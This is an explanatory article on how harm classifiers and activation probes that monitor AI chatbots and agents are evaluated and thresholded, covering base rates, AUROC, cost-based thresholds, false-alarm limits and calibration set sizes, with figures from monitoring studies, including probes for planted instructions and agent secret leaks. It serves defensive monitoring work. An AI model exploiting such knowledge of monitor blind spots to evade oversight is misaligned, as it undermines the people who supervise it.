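# Detection Rate and False-Alarm Rate in Deployed Harm Classifiers

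## What a harm classifier does and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, or an exchange between a user and an AI system, is to be harmful. A harm classifier that runs on live traffic is called a monitor. Online platforms have long used such classifiers against spam and abuse. Developers of large language models now run them alongside their chatbots and agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

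A harm classifier can miss harmful messages or flag harmless ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The number of each error also depends on how common harmful messages are. When they are rare, almost all of a classifier's alarms can be false, even if it did very well in testing.

### From a message to an alarm

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a toxic chemical and the monitor gives the request a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The request raises an alarm if the operator has set the threshold at 0.8, but passes if the threshold is 0.9. The operator also decides what happens after an alarm. The system may refuse to answer, stop partway through an answer, send the exchange to a stronger classifier that uses more compute, or queue it for a human reviewer. The operator may also count alarms against the user's account, and then warn the user or restrict or close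 the account.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that combines several of these steps to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A monitor that takes little compute scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. When the score passes a first threshold, a second classifier also reads the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the monitor, 0.45 for the second classifier). Only a high combined score leads to a refusal. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the monitor sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first threshold can be that loose because passing it doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

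### Monitors that read text and monitors that read activations

A text-based monitor is a separate model that reads only the words. Some developers fine-tune a language model for the job by training it further on labelled harmful and harmless exchanges. Others give a general-purpose model the message with a fixed instruction and take the verdict from its reply. Kramár and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 models in this second way, and they note that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving a request. A monitor that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to move, so it has a single pair of error rates on any given set of messages. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) includes a test of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, in this form. It caught 85% of the violations in one collection and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless cases. On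 AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data that an AI agent retrieves contain planted instructions, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. Monitors that grade on a coarse scale offer only a few thresholds. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built one that gave the top grade to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so every threshold at which it raised any alarm flagged at least that quarter.

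An activation-based monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the internal states of the model that is answering. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, which it recomputes layer by layer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for one pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. A probe needs access to the model's activations, so someone who sees only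 the model's text cannot use one.

### The error rates

Researchers use several names for the same few quantities. The first column below gives the terms used from here on.

| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of harmful items that raise an alarm | true-positive rate, recall |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless items that raise an alarm | false-positive rate |
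| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | prevalence |
| Flag rate | share of all items that raise an alarm, rightly or wrongly | refusal rate, where alarms block answers |
| Precision | share of alarms that are about real harm | positive predictive value |

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate at a given threshold make up the monitor's operating point. Flag rate and precision depend on the base rate too. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

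flag rate = b·d + (1 − b)·f

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

An operator can read the flag rate from the logs. Precision takes more effort to measure because someone has to check a sample of the alarms. The detection rate is the hardest to measure because harmful messages that raise no alarm look like other traffic, so operators usually estimate it on test messages known to be harmful.

The term "false positive" can mislead because its meaning depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. In the account recovery example in Bursztein (2018), *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, the classifier is meant to detect the rightful owner, so a false positive is a hacker who gets in. In harm detection, a false positive is an innocent user who gets flagged.

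All of these rates also depend on what counts as one item. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that false alarms accumulate quickly when a monitor has several chances to go off during one task. If each chance carries a 5% risk of a false alarm and the chances are independent, a harmless task with ten chances has a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. By the same formula, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per message would interrupt almost 10% of harmless ten-message conversations. The true figure would probably be lower because real messages in the same conversation resemble each other, but per-message and per-conversation rates are still not comparable.

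### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A hypothetical AI service, which later sections use again, handles 10 million exchanges a day. One in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, and the monitor detects 90% of them.

| Per day | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
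| Flag rate | 1.01% | 0.059% |
| Precision | about 0.9% | about 15% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, about one in 112 alarms is a real case, compared with about one in seven at the lower rate.

The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because they are calculated with detection fixed at 90%. Operators normally lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, which also lets more harmful exchanges through. If detection fell to 60%, there would be 600 true alarms and precision would be about 11%. Cutting one error rate tends to raise the other by more as the first gets closer to zero. In Bursztein's made-up example, cutting the share of missed attacks from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it to 0.1% might raise the false-alarm rate to 2%.

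The table also shows why people often treat flag rate and false-alarm rate as one number. When harm is rare, nearly all flagged traffic is harmless and the two rates are almost equal, as Pramod and colleagues observe. The approximation gets worse as the false-alarm rate falls towards the base rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1% the difference is negligible, but at 0.05% the flag rate is almost a fifth higher.

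The argument behind these figures is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. He began with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such chances by intuition, and this is called the base-rate fallacy.

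Axelsson then imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms along with the two real ones, a precision of about 2%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would reach 66%, and it would still be 58% if the software caught only 70% of intrusions. The false-alarm rate therefore affected precision much more than the detection rate did. He concluded that a useful system needed a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events.

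That figure rests on his assumptions and does not transfer directly to AI traffic. The number of intrusions was an educated guess. He wanted at least about half of the alarms to be real because studies of operators in power stations and other plants suggested that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. The same standard in the 10-million-exchange example would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. This standard matters most where a person has to read each alarm. An alarm that only starts another automatic check can be wrong 99 times out of 100 without taking up anyone's time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper, proposes waiting-time policies as a middle way, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system pointless.

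Test sets tend to hide this problem because researchers have to include enough harmful material to measure anything. One part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues holds 582 harmful and 583 harmless transcripts. On this even mix, a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would have a precision of about 99%, against 0.9% in the example above. Pramod and colleagues therefore reported detection at a fixed limit on false alarms instead of the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with detection rate.

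Less extreme mixes can mislead too. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents that go off course, a prompted language model reached 95.4% detection at a 5.6% false-alarm rate. With 8.1% of the cases bad, this gives a precision of about 60%, which the paper presents as the result at a realistic base rate. If 1 in 10,000 cases were bad, the same two rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) trained a probe to predict when an AI agent is about to give away a secret, and set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless calls to the model. The probe caught 82% of the leaks, but only 38 of the 1,825 test calls were leaks, so roughly three out of four alarms were false.

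### ROC curves and AUROC

A monitor with a finely graded score has a different operating point at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at all of these points. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, to the top right, where everything does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and any useful monitor's curve lies above it.

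The area under this curve, the AUROC, condenses it into one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If S⁺ is the score of the harmful item and S⁻ that of the harmless one:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A value of 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. The measure is useful because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and its expected value doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. But it averages over thresholds that no operator would use.

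Two monitors can have the same AUROC but very different detection rates when few false alarms are allowed. A hypothetical monitor that ranks 4% of harmless messages above every harmful one and gets all other comparisons right has an AUROC of 0.96, but it detects nothing at any false-alarm rate below 4%. A second ranks 92% of harmful messages above every harmless one and scatters the remaining 8% evenly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is also 0.96, but it detects 92% of harmful messages with no false alarms. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, and false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.1% cover only a thousandth of the plot's width, so a monitor that detected nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.999.

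Gao found gaps of this kind in real monitors. One monitor, which combined text and activations to recognise high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate under 5%. This was partly because Gao had only 69 harmless items for setting the threshold and left a wide safety margin, so the false-alarm rate on the test data was just 0.7%. A threshold that allowed the full 5% would presumably have detected more high-stakes requests.

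The most extreme result came from a probe that predicted whether an agent in AgentDojo would carry out a planted instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit it detected none of 38 harmful cases. It also raised no false alarms, so no case scored high enough to be flagged. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test had fewer than the 40 harmful cases that Gao had set as a minimum, and because the AUROC is for single attempts by the agent, while the detection rate is for cases of up to ten attempts each.

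A monitor with a higher AUROC can be the worse one at the threshold in use. In another of Gao's experiments, probes predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Training them to perform well only at false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls the experiment exploratory because he had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at a 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%. The experiment is therefore weak support for the training method, but one case is enough to show that AUROC and performance at a threshold can move in opposite directions.

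## Choosing a threshold from costs, a false-alarm budget or review capacity

An operator can choose a threshold by weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of misses, by setting a limit on false alarms, or by counting how many cases reviewers can read. On the same monitor and traffic, the number of false alarms can differ more than a hundredfold depending on the method.

### Minimising expected cost

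Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. A false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and for now correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)·C_FP. The expected cost of letting it pass is p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

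p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan derived a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the operator should flag even some exchanges that are almost certainly harmless.

Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only when it exceeds about 23%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) makes the general point that when costs differ between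 records, each record can have its own threshold. A monitor's operator could likewise set a lower threshold for requests about weapons than for spam.

C_FP also depends on what an alarm does, so the same rule gives a much lower threshold for starting a second automatic check than for refusing an answer. If every alarm goes to a reviewer, true alarms also have a cost. If each review costs r and an undetected harmful exchange costs H, Elkan's general formula reduces to p > r/H, so a review is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost.

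The rule can also use the likelihood ratio L, which compares how common a score is among harmful and harmless exchanges. If 2% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones get a certain score, L is 20. With b for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = L · b / (1 − b)

The cost rule requires p/(1 − p) to exceed C_FP/C_FN. Substituting the right-hand side and solving for L gives

L > (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − b) / b

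At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the last factor is 9,999. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should flag scores that are at least ten times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones. If the two errors cost the same, L has to exceed 9,999, and if no score has an L that high, the monitor should raise no alarms.

L is also the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold. An appendix published by the National Academies uses this to find the best operating point, where the slope equals the value set by the costs and the base rate.

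### Correcting for balanced training data

The first version of the rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that 20% of exchanges that score 0.2, for instance, are harmful. A monitor can be calibrated on its training data and still be far off on live traffic, because developers often train on similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

The correction is easiest in odds, p/(1 − p). If b₀ is the share of harmful examples in the training data and b the base rate in traffic, then

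odds in traffic = odds from the score × [b / (1 − b)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

For balanced data, b₀ is one half and the last bracket equals 1. A score of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, so the exchange has about a 1% chance of being harmful. To flag traffic with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a monitor trained on balanced data needs a score threshold of about 0.91.

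The training examples that Kramár and colleagues list for their Gemini probes were even further from live traffic, with 1,969 attacks among 3,175 examples. If a probe were perfectly calibrated on that mix, an input scoring 0.5 would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being an attack in traffic where 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack.

Elkan proved the correction assuming that only the base rate changes, which means that harmful messages in traffic resemble those in training, and so do harmless ones. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the same assumption for medical tests, where it is often reasonable because a disease tends to produce the same symptoms whether it is common or rare. The assumption is less safe for AI traffic. Kramár and colleagues used attack prompts selected by experts and conversations generated by a model, and real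 misusers may write differently, which adjusting for the base rate cannot correct.

Flores and colleagues point out that miscalibration does not change the decision as long as scores above the threshold correspond to true probabilities above it, and scores below it to true probabilities below it. Calibration does not make a monitor better at telling harmful from harmless messages. Pollanen (2026) proves this in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* for tools that predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial. Any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order leaves the same pairs of detection and false-alarm rates available, so calibration only helps the operator find the pair that suits the costs.

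An operator can skip calibration by trying every threshold on labelled validation data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The validation data must still represent traffic, or the operator must weight the error rates by the base rate. The operator can also build the costs into training, for example by changing the share of harmless examples. Elkan advised against changing that share for the learning methods he examined, because it had little effect on the resulting classifiers. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) raises a practical objection to MetaCost, a method that applies the costs during training: whenever the costs change, the operator has to retrain the model instead of just changing the threshold.

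### Limiting the false-alarm rate

An operator who can't quantify the harm from errors may still know how many false alarms users will tolerate. The operator can then set a limit, such as 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and look for the highest detection rate within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933, gives the best rule, which is to flag every exchange whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff λ, set so that the false-alarm rate equals the limit.

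No other rule with the same false-alarm rate can have a higher detection rate. Such a rule would have to stop flagging some exchanges and instead flag others whose ratios are below λ. Suppose the dropped exchanges make up 0.01% of harmless traffic. They then make up at least λ times 0.01% of harmful traffic, because their ratios are at least λ. The newly flagged exchanges make up the same share of harmless traffic but at most λ times 0.01% of harmful traffic, so the swap can't raise the detection rate.

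In practice the operator can set the threshold without knowing λ, by scoring a large set of harmless messages and sorting them by score. With 100,000 messages and a false-alarm limit of 0.05%, the threshold goes between the 50th and 51st highest scores. The method is easy to apply and explain because it doesn't require a base rate, error costs or calibration. If the monitor scores some harmful messages below harmless ones that have lower likelihood ratios, the threshold still keeps to the limit, but a monitor with a better ranking could detect more.

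When many messages score exactly at the cutoff, the textbook version of the lemma flags a random fraction of them to use up the limit exactly. Kramár and colleagues warn that randomised policies may be undesirable for security reasons when defending against misuse, so an operator may prefer to leave part of the limit unused.

### Filling the review queue

If people have to read each alarm, the threshold can be based on k, the number of alarms they can review in a day. The operator could rank each day's exchanges by score and send the top k to reviewers. Reviewers usually can't wait until the end of the day for that ranking, so the operator uses recent traffic to set a threshold that should produce about k alarms. With 10 million exchanges and capacity for 1,000 reviews a day, the threshold has to flag 0.01% of traffic, and the operator can check the actual share in the logs.

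Under this rule, whether one exchange gets reviewed depends on all the others. A message that would reach a reviewer on a quiet day may not on a busy one, and on a day without any harmful messages the reviewers still get 1,000 cases. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) therefore treats these dependent decisions separately from decisions made one case at a time. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) combines the two approaches by starting from the cost-based threshold and adapting it to a limit on resources. The simplest way to combine them is to use the cost-based threshold while reviewers have time for every alarm, and raise it when they don't.

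### Three thresholds for the same monitor

To compare the rules on the service with 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, we need a full ROC curve for the monitor. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the harmful average is 3.6 standard deviations higher. The monitor then detects 90% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-alarm rate, as before, and 62% at 0.05%. For a score t standard deviations above the harmless average, the likelihood ratio is L = exp(3.6t − 6.48).

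| | Cost: one miss counts as 1,000 false alarms | Limit: 0.05% false alarms | Capacity: 1,000 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| False alarms per day | about 74,000 | about 5,000 | about 600 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 877 | 622 | 402 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 11% | 40% |
| Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | 1,000 | 47 | 6 |

The last row comes from solving the cost rule backwards. If the operator with 1,000 reviews a day lowered the threshold slightly, the extra alarms would include about six false ones for each harmful exchange, so each additional catch would take about seven reviews. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, adding reviewers would be well worth the expense.

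The cost column assumes that the operator corrected for balanced training data. Without that correction, a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples would flag about 55% of harmless exchanges at the 0.1% threshold.

The rules also respond differently when harm becomes more common. Suppose harmful exchanges increase tenfold, to 10,000 a day, and the monitor works as before. The cost rule lowers the threshold, because an exchange with any given score is now more likely to be harmful. Detection rises from 88% to 96%, and false alarms rise to about 359,000 a day. A limit on the false-alarm rate leaves the threshold where it was, so detection stays at 62%. The capacity rule raises the threshold, because more harmful exchanges score high but reviewers can still take only 1,000 cases a day. Almost every case they review is now harmful, but detection drops from 40% to about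 10%.

These figures depend on the bell curves. With real monitors, some harmless messages usually get very high scores, so the precision of the capacity rule would probably be lower than shown here. The thresholds would still move in the same directions.

### The weights for Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues published the rule by which they set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried thresholds on validation data and kept the one with the lowest weighted average of error rates:

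loss = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless cybersecurity requests that look like attacks. Kramár and colleagues explain that attacks are very rare and that they wanted almost no alarms on ordinary prompts but could accept an occasional alarm on a hard negative. They wrote that "true negatives" are very rare, but presumably meant attacks.

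Their overview of the datasets lists nine error rates but marks only two for use in validation: false alarms on short ordinary prompts and misses on short attacks. This is not entirely consistent with an appendix that gives validation counts for five other sets. Neither list includes hard negatives for validation. The weight of 2 therefore did not affect the threshold, only the researchers' comparison of finished monitors on test data.

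With two error rates left, the rule minimises 50f + 5m, where f is the false-alarm rate and m the share of attacks missed. At first sight this treats a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and in live traffic a percentage point of harmless messages is far more messages than a percentage point of attacks. The expected cost per exchange is

(1 − b)·f·C_FP + b·m·C_FN

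This formula ranks thresholds in the same order as 50f + 5m if b·C_FN is one tenth of (1 − b)·C_FP. It follows that

C_FN / C_FP = (1/10) · (1 − b) / b

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is about 1,000, so under the published weights one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary messages. This is arithmetic from the weights, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim it or give the base rate of their traffic. The ratio would be about 100 if 1 in 1,000 messages were an attack, and about 10,000 if 1 in 100,000 were. The threshold would be the same in each case, because the rule does not use the base rate.

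The weight for hard negatives is equally easy to misread. If hard negatives made up 1% of traffic, weights of 2 for them and 50 for ordinary messages would make a false alarm on a hard negative count about four times as much as one on an ordinary message. The two would count equally only if hard negatives made up about 4% of traffic.

Kramár and colleagues had first given missed attacks a weight of 1. They found that this lowered false alarms but led to extremely high miss rates, so they changed the weight to 5. An appendix reports the results with the original weights. For the probe that they selected for further experiments, the test results were:

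| | Weight of a miss: 5 | Weight of a miss: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 26% | 39% |
| Misses, attacks reworded by a model | 42% | 70% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a weight of 1 makes a miss count as much as about 200 false alarms, and a weight of 5 makes it count as much as about 1,000. In the example with 10 million exchanges, going from a weight of 1 to 5 would catch about 81 more harmful exchanges a day and raise about 49,000 more false alarms, if all harmful exchanges were like the short attacks. That is about 600 false alarms for each extra catch, which is between the two values. The comparison is imperfect because changing the weights may have changed the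 probe as well as the threshold. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best one by the same weighted loss.

The choice of weights also affected which monitor ranked first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted text-based monitor, had the lowest weighted test error of 16 classifiers when a miss had a weight of 5, but ranked eighth of 15 when a miss had a weight of 1. It has no adjustable threshold and made the same errors in both comparisons.

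The formula as printed doesn't quite give the published test errors. It gives them only if each of the five attack test sets has a weight of 2 instead of 5, or 0.4 instead of 1 in the appendix. With those weights, attacks as a group still have one tenth of the weight of ordinary traffic, or one fiftieth in the appendix, so the ratios of 1,000 and 200 don't change.

Kramár and colleagues also sometimes used hard limits on the false-alarm rate but found the results too confusing because of discontinuities. With a hard limit, a single extra false alarm can make an acceptable monitor unacceptable. Early in the project, they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search for better probe designs. For that search, they scored each design by the largest of several weighted errors instead of the average, with a weight of 200 for false alarms on ordinary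 traffic and 4 for missed attacks. Under this rule, a design's score improves only when its largest weighted error falls. With these weights, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% counts as much as a miss rate of 5%.

None of these weights came from an estimate of what an error costs. The researchers report that they chose the final set after the first missed too many attacks. This is a sensible approach, but it means the weights reflect their judgement about which pair of error rates is acceptable.

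### When nobody can estimate the cost of a miss

The cost rule requires a value for C_FN, which is unknown for the most serious harms. Most missed requests for help with a weapon would probably lead to nothing, but one might contribute to a catastrophe. The expected cost of a miss is a tiny probability multiplied by enormous damage, and an estimate of either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. This makes the threshold uncertain too. In the bell-curve example, counting a miss as 100 false alarms gives a false-alarm rate of 0.10% and a detection rate of 70%. Counting it as 10,000 gives 3.6% and 96%. Both are defensible guesses for a severe harm, but the second produces about 35 times as many false alarms.

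Defenders of the cost rule can reply that refusing to name a cost doesn't avoid the question. Any threshold on a finely graded score implies a ratio:

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − b) / (b · L at the threshold)

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) examines a popular way of setting thresholds in medicine, which maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This method implicitly fixes a cost ratio, meaning how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, that depends on how common the disease is. Smits doubted that this ratio reflects what doctors want. For a harm with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same method would treat a miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), on aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgement. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) add that nobody can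 make this judgement well without information about the base rate.

The reply's algebra is correct, but it doesn't tell an operator how bad a miss is. It also requires the base rate and the likelihood ratio near the threshold, which are hard to measure for rare harms. In the example above, a 0.05% limit on false alarms implied that a miss is 47 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in 100,000 exchanges were harmful, the same threshold would imply that a miss is 467 times as bad.

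An implied ratio may not reflect a preference, either. The operator with 1,000 reviews a day probably doesn't believe that a miss is only six times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is low because the operator has too few reviewers.

The implied ratio is still a useful check, because even a rough range for the costs can rule out a threshold. In an example about syphilis, Flores and colleagues take a missed case to be 10 to 100 times worse than unnecessary treatment. Their method averages a classifier's performance over a range of conditions instead of assuming a single value. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* also recommends scoring classifiers over a bounded range of thresholds where bounds are available.

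For severe misuse, an operator could therefore set the threshold by a false-alarm limit or by review capacity, calculate the implied ratio for several plausible base rates, and check whether it is defensible. A ratio of six for help with a biological weapon would be indefensible under almost any estimate of the damage. The operator would then need a lower threshold, more reviewers or a better monitor.

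## Measuring a small false-alarm rate and holding it in use

To limit the false-alarm rate, an operator sets the threshold using a calibration set, a collection of harmless messages not used in training. Measuring a small rate requires a large calibration set, and the estimate holds only while live traffic resembles that set.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A monitor that raises no alarms on 20 harmless messages may still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate each message has a 95% chance of passing, so all 20 pass with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With m messages and a permitted rate α, the probability is (1 − α)^m. An operator who accepts a risk δ of being wrong therefore needs (1 − α)^m to be at most δ, which means

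m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao uses this condition to decide whether a calibration set is large enough to set any threshold at all. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) it gives these minimums:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Independent harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For a small false-alarm limit α, the minimum number of harmless examples is about 3/α. An operator with a 5% limit and exactly 59 examples has to set the threshold at their highest score. On average, only one new harmless message in 60 scores above that threshold, so the monitor flags about 1.7% of harmless traffic when it could flag 5%, and it misses harm that a lower threshold would have caught.

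A larger calibration set allows a lower threshold. Gao sorts the set's m scores from highest to lowest. If the r-th score is the threshold, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution across possible calibration sets, with mean r/(m + 1). Gao chooses the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the limit. With a 5% limit and 100 examples, the threshold is the second-highest score and the expected false-alarm rate is 2.0%. With 372 examples, the threshold is the twelfth-highest score and the expected rate is 3.2%.

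In the earlier example of 100,000 harmless messages and a limit of 0.05%, a threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05% on the calibration set, but the true rate would exceed the limit about half the time. Under this rule, 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit requires raising the threshold to the 39th highest score.

Gao's rule raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. When a monitor grades coarsely, many harmless messages can share the threshold score, and flagging all of them could push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

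The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as live traffic. Fifty versions of one message provide little more information than one. A calibration set from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, supports a claim about production traffic only if the two are similar.

### Repeated chances to raise an alarm

The formula behind the earlier figure of 40% over ten chances is general. With n independent chances and a false-alarm rate of p at each, the risk of at least one false alarm is

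1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23% over five chances and 64% over twenty. To keep that probability at 5% over a ten-chance task, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per chance.

When the chances are not independent, the rate per task can be lower or higher. If the same harmless tasks set off the monitor at every chance, the rate per task is p. If no task sets it off twice, the rate is n times p, up to 100%. A 5% rate per message can therefore mean anything from 5% to 50% per ten-message task. Collecting more single messages cannot narrow this range, because they don't show how alarms cluster within tasks.

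Gao's solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so he takes the highest score from each harmless task and applies the ranking rule to those scores. This requires no assumption about how messages within a task are related, but each task counts as only one example. A thousand messages from 50 tasks provide only 50 examples, which is too few to set a threshold for a 5% limit.

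The right unit for the false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks a single answer, the rate per message describes what users experience. If it ends an agent's task or sends a whole conversation to a reviewer, the operator needs the rate per task or per conversation.

### Gao's thresholds on new data

Gao set thresholds this way for monitors in four settings, then applied them unchanged to test data. Three of the settings were discussed earlier: high-stakes requests, refusals by a small Llama model, and planted instructions in AgentDojo. The fourth is ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent uses customer-management software in a browser and the monitors predict whether the agent will fail its task.

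Every row in the table is for a monitor that combined text and activations, except the row for the probe that averaged activations over the whole request. The percentages are the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate on test data.

| Setting | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
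| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | none set | none set |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both thresholds, and no monitor achieved it. For high-stakes requests, the wide safety margin described earlier left more than three quarters of the false-alarm allowance unused even at the 10% threshold. For refusals, there were enough harmless examples, and the false-alarm rate came close to the 10% limit. Setting the 5% threshold without a safety margin would have raised the refusal probe's detection only from 72% to 75%. Most of the remaining misses were refused requests that scored no higher than many requests that weren't refused, and a larger calibration set can't fix that.

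The refusal test was also flawed because 207 of its 969 requests appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor's results were similar, with a detection rate of 71% at a 2.1% false-alarm rate and 77% at 7.2%.

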